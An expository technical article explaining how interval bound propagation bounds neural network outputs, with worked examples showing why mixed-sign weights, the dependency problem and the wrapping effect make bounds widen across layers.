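# How interval bounds widen through neural network layers with mixed-sign weights

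## What does a weight matrix do to a box of inputs?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs when the input may lie anywhere in a given range. It computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer, and these intervals are the only information it passes from one layer to the next. A neuron's true value always lies within its interval, but the interval can be much wider than the range of true values. A large part of the excess comes from the way positive and negative weights enter the calculation.

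The networks are chains of affine and activation layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, so each output neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*). A convolution's weight matrix has many zeros, because each output depends on only a small window of inputs, and many repeated entries. An activation layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each neuron separately, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit.

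### The input box and what a proof needs

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier switch its answer. To study this, researchers fix a data point, such as a photograph with brightness values from 0 to 1, and consider every image in which no value differs from the original by more than some ε. These images form a box with one interval per coordinate. Its centre c is the original image. In every coordinate, its radius (half the length of the interval) is ε and its width (the full length) is 2ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Each image has 3,072 values, so the box has 3,072 dimensions and 2^3072 corners.

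The radii can differ between coordinates. A pixel at 0.95 cannot rise by 0.1, because brightness stops at 1. Its interval is [0.85, 1], with centre 0.925 and radius 0.075, so it is best to write the radius as a vector r with one entry per coordinate. Some theoretical work ignores the cut-off at 0 and 1 and keeps the full box. A guarantee for the full box also holds for the trimmed one, because the full box contains it.

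Attacking a network without breaking it does not guarantee that no input in the box will. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small convolutional network on an image of a handwritten eight. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the network's error. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, with ε = 0.1, the network still classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a finite set of test inputs, however well chosen, leaves infinitely many others untried.

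Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has such a property is NP-complete, and the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. The practical alternative is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from the box, then check that set. If the lower bound on the correct class's logit is above the upper bound on every other logit, no perturbation in the box can change the classification. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the computed set may simply be too large. Unnecessarily wide bounds can therefore prevent the check from proving that a robust network is robust.

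Interval arithmetic is much older than its use in neural networks. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, were the first to train a certifiably robust network with interval bounds. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues made the approach more effective, cutting the verified error rate on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%. Certified training optimises a network against an upper bound on its worst-case loss, or an approximation built from such bounds. The best current methods still rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

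Verifiers that aim for tighter results often start with IBP too. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that runs IBP to find which ReLU neurons could switch between on and off within the box, then runs CROWN. CROWN takes more computation, and its bounds are linear functions of earlier neurons instead of plain numbers. On its own, IBP can be very weak. When George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on thirty properties of digit classifiers in *TorchLean*, IBP proved none and CROWN proved six.

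### Deriving the rule

Take one output of an affine layer. Its value is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the w's are one row of W, and each input xⱼ may lie anywhere between a lower end lⱼ and an upper end uⱼ. The task is to find the largest and smallest possible y.

Each input appears in exactly one term of the sum, and the inputs in a box can vary independently, so we can maximise each term separately. The term wⱼxⱼ is largest at the upper end of xⱼ's interval if wⱼ is positive, and at the lower end if wⱼ is negative, because the term then decreases as xⱼ increases. To minimise the sum, we use the opposite ends.

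To write this for all outputs at once, split W into two matrices. W⁺ keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ keeps the negative entries, with their minus signs, and has zeros elsewhere. Then

upper end of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

lower end of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the formula this way. Some authors instead store the negative part as a positive number and put a minus sign in the formula. Both conventions give the same bounds, but mixing them gives wrong ones.

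Now put the centre and radius in place of the two ends: l = c − r and u = c + r. The upper end becomes

W⁺(c + r) + W⁻(c − r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)c + b + (W⁺ − W⁻)r.

The sum W⁺ + W⁻ is just W. The difference W⁺ − W⁻ leaves the positive entries alone and flips the negative ones, which gives the matrix |W|, that is, W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The lower end works out the same except for a minus sign in front of the last term. So the output box has

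centre Wc + b and radius |W|r.

The layer maps the centre of the box as it would any other input. It multiplies the radius by |W|, the matrix of the weights' absolute values, and the bias has no effect on the radius. Since the width is twice the radius, |W| also maps input widths to output widths, so an author can track either one.

Gowal and colleagues prefer the centre-radius form because it needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, while the W⁺ and W⁻ form needs four. They say bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes.

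Suppose a row has weights 3, −2 and 1 and zero bias, and the input box has centre (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and radius 0.1 in each coordinate.

| Input | Weight | Interval | Value that makes y largest | Value that makes y smallest | Contribution to the radius of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | −2 | [0.3, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x₃ | 1 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

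The centre of y is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.9, and its radius is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so y lies in [0.3, 1.5]. Substituting the inputs in the fourth column gives 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, which confirms the upper end.

The −2 does not narrow the interval, even though its sign is opposite to that of the 3, because the inputs in a box can vary independently. Multiplying the radius by W itself gives 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, and so a range of [0.7, 1.1] for y. But the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) is in the box and gives y = 1.5, which is outside that range. The 0.2 is how far y moves when all three inputs rise by 0.1 together.

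Multiplying an interval by a negative weight swaps its endpoints but scales its width by the same factor as a positive weight of equal magnitude. Multiplying [0.3, 0.5] by −2 gives [−1.0, −0.6], which has width 0.4, the same as after multiplying by +2. When inputs vary independently, the widths of the terms add. Flipping the sign of a weight can therefore change the centre of the output interval but not its radius, so x₁ − x₂ has an interval exactly as wide as x₁ + x₂. Opposing terms could cancel only if their inputs varied together, and a box can't represent that dependence.

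When every input has the same radius ε, the output radius is ε times the row's growth factor, which is the sum of the absolute weights in the row (6 in the example). The largest growth factor over all rows, called the infinity norm of W, limits how much the layer can enlarge the largest input radius. Many small weights can add up to a large growth factor. A neuron that takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, with weights averaging 0.01 in absolute value, has a growth factor of about 31, so it turns an input radius of 8/255 into an output radius of nearly 1.

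The growth factor can also be less than 1. For example, the row 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 has a factor of 0.6, so it shrinks a radius of 0.1 to 0.06. Melis and colleagues describe the box as increasing at every layer, which is mostly but not always true with the usual weights. A weight can never subtract from the radius that the other weights have produced.

### Exact for each output, taken alone

After a single affine layer, the interval for each output is exact, however wide it is. The output reaches each end of the interval at some input in the box, so no smaller interval would be correct. It reaches the upper end at the corner of the box where each coordinate is moved from the center by its full radius in the direction of its weight's sign.

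Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *InTAct*, a method for training a network on new tasks without degrading its performance on old ones. The method records the box of activations that earlier tasks produced, then computes how far a change in a layer's weights could shift the layer's outputs anywhere in that box. For one affine layer, these formulas give the exact minimum and maximum shift. The method bounds one layer at a time because intervals propagated through a deep network become too loose to be useful. LeCates and Wu's tool skips the CROWN pass for a linear layer that takes the input directly, because the interval bounds there are already exact and CROWN can't tighten them.

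The bounds are exact for each output separately but not for the outputs jointly, because different outputs generally reach their extremes at different corners of the box. If the example has a second output with weights 1, 1 and 1, that output has centre 1.1 and radius 0.3, so its maximum is 1.4, which it reaches at (0.6, 0.5, 0.3). The first output reaches its maximum of 1.5 only at (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), where the second output is 1.2, so no input gives 1.5 and 1.4 at once.

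The pairs of values that the two outputs can take form a slanted hexagon in the plane. The box around it is 1.2 wide and 0.6 high, and the hexagon fills five ninths of it. The hexagon touches all four sides, so no smaller box contains it. No input produces the pairs in the other four ninths, but a second affine layer receives only the box, so it has to allow for them as well.

The network applies an activation function between affine layers. An increasing function such as the ReLU takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of an interval, so applying it to the two ends again gives exact bounds for each neuron. For example, the ReLU maps [−0.2, 1.0] to [0, 1.0].

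IBP starts with the data point as centre and ε as radius, applies the |W| rule, passes the two ends through the activation, converts them back to a centre and a radius, and repeats this for each layer. If the box at one layer contains every value the neurons there can take, the box computed from it contains every value at the next layer, so by induction the final box is valid. George and colleagues built a core of IBP on this argument in the proof assistant Lean, where a computer checks each step. Ordinary implementations use floating-point arithmetic, so the guarantee holds only up to rounding error, as LeCates and Wu note for their own tool.

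## Why are the bounds exact after one layer and too wide after two?

Suppose a network has two linear layers with no activation function between them. The first computes hidden values h = W₁x, and the second computes outputs z = W₂h. We can leave out biases because they only move the centre of a box. Researchers call such a stack a deep linear network, and use it as a model because they can calculate its boxes with simple formulas.

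Since z = W₂W₁x, the two layers together act like one layer whose weight matrix is the product W₂W₁. The |W| rule is exact for one layer, so the smallest box that contains every true output has radius

|W₂W₁|r,

where r is the radius vector of the input box. This is the optimal box. IBP never forms the product. It applies the rule to the first layer, which gives the hidden values a radius of |W₁|r, and then applies it to the second. The resulting box, the layer-wise box, has radius

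|W₂||W₁|r.

The two boxes have the same centre. Their widths differ only because IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix entry before multiplying the matrices, whereas for the optimal box this is done after multiplying.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) proves the same for any number of layers L. The optimal radius is |W_L⋯W₂W₁|r and the layer-wise radius is |W_L|⋯|W₂||W₁|r. The proof is by induction. For one layer, both formulas reduce to the |W| rule. If they hold for m layers, they also hold for m+1. For the optimal box, multiplying the first m matrices gives a single matrix P, so the network is one layer with weights W_{m+1}P and its radius is |W_{m+1}P|r. For the layer-wise box, IBP multiplies the previous radius by |W_{m+1}|, which adds a factor on the left of the product.

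### Cancellation between paths

Multiplying out the matrices shows what IBP loses. The effect of input j on output i is the entry in row i and column j of W₂W₁, which is a sum over the hidden neurons k:

W₂[i,1]·W₁[1,j] + W₂[i,2]·W₁[2,j] + … + W₂[i,d]·W₁[d,j].

Each term is the product of the two weights on one path through the network, from input j to hidden neuron k to output i. The network adds these products with their signs, so a positive path can cancel a negative one. The corresponding entry of |W₂||W₁| is the sum of their absolute values. This sum is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed sum, so the layer-wise box always contains the optimal one. It is larger whenever two paths between the same input and output have products of opposite sign and that input's radius is above zero.

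For a small example, let both weight matrices have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let each of the two inputs range over [−1, 1]. Then

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂,

z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and z₂ = h₁ − h₂.

Four paths lead to z₁:

| Path | First weight | Second weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ → h₂ → z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ → h₁ → z₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ → h₂ → z₁ | −1 | 1 | −1 |

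The weights of the two paths from x₁ to z₁ add up to 2, and those of the two paths from x₂ cancel, so z₁ = 2x₁. Similarly, z₂ = 2x₂, so each output has a true radius of 2. IBP correctly gives the hidden values radii of (2, 2). It then adds these to get a radius of 4 for each output, and half of the radius for z₁ comes from x₂, which cannot change z₁.

Changing the −1 in each matrix to 1 gives a network that computes z₁ = z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂, which reaches 4 when both inputs are 1. IBP returns [−4, 4] for both networks because it computes radii using only the absolute values of the weights. This interval is exact for the second network and twice as wide as the true range for the first. In general, the IBP radius of a linear network equals the true radius of the same network with all minus signs removed from its weights.

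### The corner that no input reaches

In the example, the extra width comes from the box that IBP passes on from the hidden layer, in which h₁ and h₂ each range over [−2, 2]. Both intervals are exact, because h₁ = 2 when both inputs are 1, and h₂ = 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. But the box also contains the point where h₁ and h₂ are both 2, which no allowed input produces. When h₁ = 2, h₂ must be 0, and for both to be 2, x₁ would have to be 2, which is outside the input box.

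The pairs the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The diamond touches all four sides of the box but fills only half of its area and contains none of its corners. The second layer computes z₁ = h₁ + h₂, which is at most 2 over the diamond but reaches 4 over the box, at the corner (2, 2). The extreme values of z₂ over the box are at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which no input reaches either.

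*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that IBP admits combinations of values that are possible for each neuron separately but not for the neurons together. One remedy in that paper is to bound the sums and differences of pairs of neurons as well as the neurons themselves. In this example, limits on h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ would describe the diamond exactly.

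How much too wide the bounds are after a second layer depends on how that layer combines the hidden values. The three-input example from the previous section produced two outputs, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with radii 0.6 and 0.3. If a second layer adds them, it computes 4x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, which has a true radius of 0.7. If it subtracts the second from the first, it computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, which has a true radius of 0.5. IBP adds the two radii in both cases and gets 0.9.

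A single layer uses each input only once per output. In the two-layer example, x₂ appears twice in the formula for z₁, once inside h₁ and once inside h₂, and IBP widens the bounds by letting the two occurrences take different values. Interval arithmetic treats repeated variables this way in any expression. Krukowski and colleagues call this the dependency problem in *InTAct* and give a simple example: if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

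### The wrapping effect

A linear map turns a box into a tilted shape with flat sides. If the matrix is square and invertible, the shape is a parallelepiped, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram. Otherwise it may be flattened or have more sides, like the hexagon in the earlier example. IBP encloses the tilted shape in an upright box and passes that box to the next layer, which tilts all of it, including the corners IBP added. IBP then encloses the result in a still larger box.

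Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect, and they knew about it long before anyone applied interval bounds to neural networks. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) traces it to Ramon Moore, who observed it in 1965 while computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. The starting point is known only to lie in a box, and the method has to enclose every solution that starts there. It advances in short time steps and draws a new box after each one. The new box contains points that no original solution passes through, and the method must then also follow the solutions that start at those points, so the enclosure keeps growing.

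Moore's standard example is a differential equation whose solutions move in circles around the origin, so a square of starting points rotates without changing size. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) works through the numbers for a square 0.1 wide. Turning a square by an angle θ and drawing an upright box around it multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 for 45°. After the first 45° turn, the box is about 0.141 wide, and no smaller upright box would contain the tilted square. After the second, the true square is upright again and 0.1 wide, but the computed box is 0.2 wide. After eight turns, the square is back where it started, and the computed box is 1.6 wide.

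The weight matrix in the two-layer example does almost the same thing. It reflects and rotates the plane by multiples of 45° and also stretches it by √2, so the interval bounds are again exact after the first application and twice too wide after the second.

The loss depends on how the calculation is divided into steps, even when the overall map stays the same. A quarter turn in a single step sends an upright square to an upright square, and the formula gives a factor of 1. Two turns of 45° give a factor of 2, three turns of 30° give about 2.5, and ninety turns of 1° give about 4.7. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) note in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* that solvers for differential equations have this problem too, and that they overestimate more as the time steps get smaller. They apply the idea of wrapping to neural networks and show that using the |W| rule layer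 after layer gives bounds that are far from the best.

### Exact steps do not make an exact chain

IBP's bounds can be too wide even for a network made only of linear layers. IBP computes exact bounds for each layer only over the box that layer receives, and from the second layer on, that box can contain points that no network input can produce.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) makes this mistake. The paper studies a classifier that reads a text one token at a time, multiplying an internal state vector by a fixed matrix A at each step and adding a term for the new token. Reading a long text is therefore like passing through many linear layers that share their weights. Thapliyal bounds the state with the usual split into positive and negative weights, and describes the resulting interval as the tightest possible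 for the whole sequence. Yet the proof in the appendix uses the correct recursion, which multiplies the state's radius by |A| at every step. After k steps, the bound has therefore scaled a disturbance by |A|ᵏ, while the disturbance's true effect depends on |Aᵏ|.

A small case shows how far apart these can be. Let A be 0.45 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let each token disturb both coordinates of the state by up to 1. The radius of each coordinate is a sum over the current token, the one before it, and so on:

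true radius: 1 + 0.9 + 0.405 + 0.3645 + … ≈ 3.2

IBP radius: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 10.

The first two terms agree because they involve at most one multiplication by A. From the third term on, the paths cancel in the true sum but not in the IBP sum. The absolute weights in every row of this A add up to less than 1, so it meets the paper's condition for stable bounds. Thapliyal is right that the reachable interval of a linear classifier can be computed exactly, but doing so requires multiplying the matrices together before taking absolute values. The IBP intervals are still valid, but they may fail to certify some safe texts.

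In other cases, the IBP interval grows without limit even though the true values settle. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) describes a signal-processing filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small input. When Revol ran the filter with random inputs from the permitted range, the values settled at about 14. With interval arithmetic, the width was 0.1 at the first step, 117 at the tenth and about 10³³ at the hundredth. The filter is stable because it subtracts the 0.9 term, but the recursion for the widths adds that term.

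### Measuring the overestimation

The overestimation factor of an output is the width of its layer-wise interval divided by the width of its optimal interval. It is 1 when IBP is exact and greater than 1 otherwise. In the two-layer example it is 2 for both outputs. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues give an example where it is 7. In it, x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1], and the quantities 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z are added. The sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two quantities separately and gives [−5, 9], which is 14 wide instead of 2.

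Mao and colleagues use the inverse of the overestimation factor, which they call tightness and write as τ. It is the optimal radius divided by the layer-wise radius, so it lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means the bound is exact. Tightness remains usable when an output does not vary. If we fix x₂ in the two-layer example and let only x₁ vary, then z₂ = 2x₂ is constant, but IBP still gives it a radius of 2. Its tightness is 0, whereas computing its overestimation factor would require dividing by zero. The bound for z₁ is now exact, with a tightness of 1. Both measures can therefore differ between outputs and change with the shape of the input box.

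Neither of them measures how wide the box is. The network without minus signs had a tightness of 1 even though its outputs had a radius of 4. If we halve every weight in the original two-layer example, the layer-wise radius falls from 4 to 1 and the true radius falls from 2 to 0.5, so the tightness is still 0.5. Shi and colleagues use the word "tightness" differently, for the size of the layer-wise box, which does change when the weights are rescaled. Rescaling alone does not make a linear network easier to verify, because it shrinks the differences between the logits by the same factor as the bounds, so a proof that failed before still fails.

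### When the extra width defeats a proof

A verifier can bound the logit of each wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, instead of comparing the logits' separate intervals, and check that this difference stays below zero. Mao and colleagues prove that the classifier is robust if and only if the optimal upper bounds on these differences are all negative.

The bounds also depend on how a verifier computes the difference between logits, because the subtraction is itself a linear layer. Suppose two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, each have radius 1, and the logits are 2h₁ + h₂ for the correct class and h₁ + h₂ for the wrong one. The logits have radii 3 and 2, so subtracting their intervals gives a radius of 5. But the wrong logit minus the correct one is −h₁, which has a radius of 1. A verifier can avoid this widening by subtracting the rows of the last weight matrix first and bounding the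 result in one step.

Activation functions between layers usually prevent the earlier matrices from being merged in the same way. With a ReLU after the first layer of the two-layer example, the reachable hidden values form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). IBP passes on the square from 0 to 2 in both coordinates, which includes the still unreachable corner (2, 2). The upper bound on z₁ is therefore still 4, although the true maximum is 2.

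*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can make a proof fail. Its example is a small ReLU network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that the network assigns every such input to class 1. After the first linear layer and the ReLU, the IBP box is the smallest box around the set of values the network can produce, but it also contains points that no input produces. The last linear layer turns this box into bounds on the logits. The logit of class 2 minus the logit of class 1 is never higher than −0.3, so the network assigns every input to class 1. But the IBP upper bound on this difference is 0.6, so IBP can't prove it. Mao and colleagues use the same example and add the optimal box for the logits, which is small enough to prove that every input is assigned to class 1.

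## How fast does the overestimation compound across given layers?

The two-layer example in the previous section used the matrix H, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), in both layers, and its IBP bounds were twice as wide as the true output range. We now add more layers of H, with each input again ranging over [−1, 1].

IBP multiplies the radii by |H| at every layer. All four entries of |H| are 1, so each new radius is the sum of the two old ones. The two radii are equal, so they double at every layer and reach 2^k after k layers. The true radii grow more slowly because H times H is twice the identity matrix, so two layers together only double each coordinate. After an even number of layers, the true radius is therefore 2^(k/2). After an odd number, the last H doubles the radius again, so it is 2^((k+1)/2).

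| Layers | IBP radius | True radius | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

The overestimation factor doubles at every second layer and stays the same at the others. An odd-numbered layer receives an upright square of true values, for which the |W| rule is exact, so the true radius and the IBP radius both double. An even-numbered layer receives a diamond and turns it back into an upright square with the same radius, but IBP still doubles its radius. The factor therefore multiplies by √2 per layer on average, reaching 1,024 after 20 layers and more than a million after 40.

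### What limits the growth

The layer-wise box always contains the optimal one, so the overestimation factor is never below 1. The smallest factor in a layer also never falls as more layers follow. Suppose that at some layer every IBP radius Rⱼ is at least f times the true radius tⱼ of the same neuron. An output of the next layer, with weights wⱼ, has the IBP radius

|w₁|R₁ + |w₂|R₂ + … + |wₙ|Rₙ,

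which is at least f times |w₁|t₁ + |w₂|t₂ + … + |wₙ|tₙ. The true radius of the output cannot exceed this last sum, because neuron j can move the output by at most |wⱼ|tⱼ. So the IBP radius of the output is again at least f times its true radius.

If the bounds on every neuron in a layer are at least twice as wide as the true range, so are the bounds on every later output. An output can still be overestimated by a smaller factor than some neuron in an earlier layer, for instance if it gives that neuron a weight of zero.

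In the other direction, the growth factors from the first section limit the size of the IBP box. A neuron's radius is at most the sum of its absolute weights times the largest radius in the layer below. Over k layers, with an input radius of ε in every coordinate, this gives

largest IBP radius ≤ ε · ‖W₁‖∞ · ‖W₂‖∞ ⋯ ‖W_k‖∞,

where ‖W‖∞ is the infinity norm, the largest such sum in W. For H, every row sum is 2, and the IBP radius of 2^k is exactly at this limit. The same holds whenever all the rows within each layer have equal sums.

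When row sums differ within a layer, the limit can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a largest row sum of 2, so the limit is 4ε, but IBP gives the exact radius, ε, for both outputs. The limit is too high because no path through the network uses both of the neurons with the largest row sums.

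The product of absolute row sums limits how wide the box can get, but it doesn't limit the overestimation factor. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1) has absolute row sums of 2, like H, but both its outputs equal x₁ − x₂, so applying it a second time always gives zero. IBP still doubles the radius at every layer, while the true radius is zero from the second layer on, so the tightness is 0 and the overestimation factor is infinite.

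IBP can badly overestimate a small box too. With H multiplied by 0.45, as in the text classifier example, the IBP radius after ten layers is 0.35 times the input radius, but the true radius is only 0.011 times. IBP overestimates the radius by a factor of 32, the same as for ten layers of H itself.

### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects space, so two inputs stay the same Euclidean distance apart through any number of orthogonal layers. Interval boxes can still grow very quickly through these layers.

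In each row of an orthogonal matrix, the squares of the weights add up to 1, but the absolute weights can add up to more. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much more. Applied to the n absolute weights and a list of n ones, it gives

|w₁| + … + |wₙ| ≤ √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) · √(1 + … + 1) = √n.

One orthogonal layer widens a box with equal radii by at most √n, a limit Revol also uses. The absolute weights in each row sum to at least 1, because their squares sum to 1 and no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, which makes each |wⱼ| at least wⱼ².

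Both extremes occur. A permutation matrix, which only reorders the coordinates, has a single 1 in each row. It turns an upright box into an upright box without widening it, however many such layers follow each other. The absolute values in a row sum to √n only if they all equal 1/√n. Hadamard matrices, which consist of 1s and −1s and have perpendicular rows, meet this condition when divided by √n, which also makes them orthogonal. If H is a Hadamard matrix, arranging four copies of H in a square and reversing the signs of the last copy gives a Hadamard matrix of twice the size. Repeating this step from the 1×1 matrix [1] gives one for every power of two.

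Because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, the true radius of a stack of orthogonal layers with input radius ε stays between ε and ε√n at every depth. IBP, however, can multiply the radius by √n at every layer. With 64 neurons per layer and scaled Hadamard matrices, it multiplies the radius by 8 each time. After five layers, the IBP radius is 32,768ε and the true radius is at most 8ε, so IBP overestimates the radius by a factor of at least 4,096.

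### Random orthogonal layers

Krukowski and colleagues show in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* that a typical orthogonal matrix comes close to the worst case, which Hadamard matrices reach. They study orthogonal layers because they consider them a natural way to initialise a deep network.

If we choose an orthogonal matrix at random, with no direction favoured, each of its rows is a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions. For large n, a single coordinate of such a point behaves almost like a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Its absolute value averages √(2/(πn)), and a row has n of them, so the average row sum is about

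n · √(2/(πn)) = √(2n/π).

This is about 80% of the maximum, √n. One random orthogonal layer therefore widens a box with equal radii by about √(2n/π).

The averages multiply across independently chosen layers, so after k layers the IBP radius is about (√(2n/π))^k times the input radius. The true radius barely changes after the first layer, because the product of independent random orthogonal matrices is another random orthogonal matrix. It is about √(2n/π) times the input radius at any depth. The overestimation factor is the ratio of the two radii, (√(2n/π))^(k−1).

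For layers of 100 neurons, √(2n/π) is 7.98, so IBP multiplies the radius by about 8 per layer:

| Layers | IBP radius ÷ input radius | True radius ÷ input radius | Overestimation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 508 | 8.0 | 64 |
| 4 | 4,050 | 8.0 | 508 |
| 5 | 32,300 | 8.0 | 4,050 |

If the input radius is 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, the outputs after five layers have a true radius of about 0.25, but IBP gives them a radius of about 1,000. With five layers, the overestimation factor is proportional to the square of the layer width n, so layers of 1,000 neurons would give a factor of about 405,000.

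The theorem of Krukowski and colleagues holds only for randomly chosen orthogonal maps, although they state it for any sequence of them. The identity matrix is orthogonal, for example, but a stack of identity layers leaves every box unchanged. Their proof applies a result about randomly chosen matrices at each layer.

The paper gives the variance of the row sum as approximately 1 + 1/π, or 1.32, but a direct calculation gives a much smaller value. The squares of a row's entries add up to 1, and each of the n(n − 1) products of two different entries has an average absolute value of 2/(πn), so the squared row sum averages 1 + 2(n − 1)/π. Subtracting the square of the average row sum, which is about (2n + 1)/π, leaves 1 − 3/π, or about 0.045.

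The theorem's conclusion still holds after this correction, and the smaller variance strengthens it. Krukowski and colleagues need the row sums to lie close to their average so that the box leaving each layer has nearly equal radii. The standard deviation is about 0.21 instead of 1.15, so with 100 neurons almost all row sums are between 7.4 and 8.6.

### The same matrix at every layer

For an arbitrary sequence of matrices, the only general way to find the overestimation factor is to compare their product with the product of their absolute values. In *Taylor forms*, a review of interval methods, Neumaier (2002) remarks that the sizes and signs of the coefficients determine how much wrapping occurs, and that a complete analysis is possible only in simple, well-structured cases. One such case is when every layer uses the same matrix W, as in the text classifier, which applies W for each new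 token.

After k layers, the IBP radius is |W|ᵏr and the true radius is |Wᵏ|r. The spectral radius describes how fast such powers grow. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the number by which it does so. The spectral radius, written ρ, is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, as *What Is the Spectral Radius of a Matrix?* (2024) defines it. In the long run, the entries of Wᵏ grow or shrink by a factor of about ρ(W) per layer, and those of |W|ᵏ by about ρ(|W|). The overestimation factor therefore grows roughly like

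(ρ(|W|) / ρ(W))ᵏ.

The eigenvalues of H are √2 and −√2, and those of |H| are 2 and 0. The ratio of the largest absolute eigenvalue of |H| to that of H is 2/√2 = √2, which is the average growth per layer in the table for H.

An orthogonal matrix has a spectral radius of 1, so for orthogonal W the ratio is ρ(|W|). The spectral radius of a matrix without negative entries lies between its smallest and largest row sums. For a random orthogonal W with 100 rows, the row sums of |W| are all close to 8, so ρ(|W|) is too. Using the same random orthogonal matrix at every layer therefore makes the IBP box grow about as fast as choosing a new one each time.

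Revol's filter, whose true values settled while its interval widths grew without limit, fits the rule closely. Its matrix has a spectral radius of 0.949, which rises to 2.208 when the minus sign is removed. Between the tenth and twentieth steps, the interval width in Revol's table grows by about 2,750 times, which matches 2.208 to the tenth power. The matrix's largest row sum is 2.7, so the row-sum limit allows growth of about 20,600 times over ten steps. The spectral radius with the minus sign removed predicts the growth much better because it accounts for how the two coordinates feed into each other, while the row-sum limit assumes the worst row at every step.

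Neumaier proves that this exponential growth is unavoidable when the spectral radius ρ(|W|) is above 1. Like every nonnegative matrix, |W| has a nonnegative eigenvector u whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius. If the error box has a radius of at least δu after the first step, for some small δ > 0, each further step multiplies this lower bound by ρ(|W|), so the radius after t steps is at least ρ(|W|)^(t−1) · δu. Rounding errors are enough to make δ positive, so the bounds grow even if the input is known exactly.

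Neumaier's own example is a matrix with rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so small differences eventually double at each step. The absolute values in each row add up to 10, so the IBP radius grows tenfold per step from a box with equal radii. In the long run, the overestimation factor therefore grows fivefold per step, which is the ratio of the spectral radii. After five steps, the factor is about 490 for one output and 450 for the other, compared with 5⁵ = 3,125. It stays several times below 5ᵏ because the true radius more than doubles per step at first.

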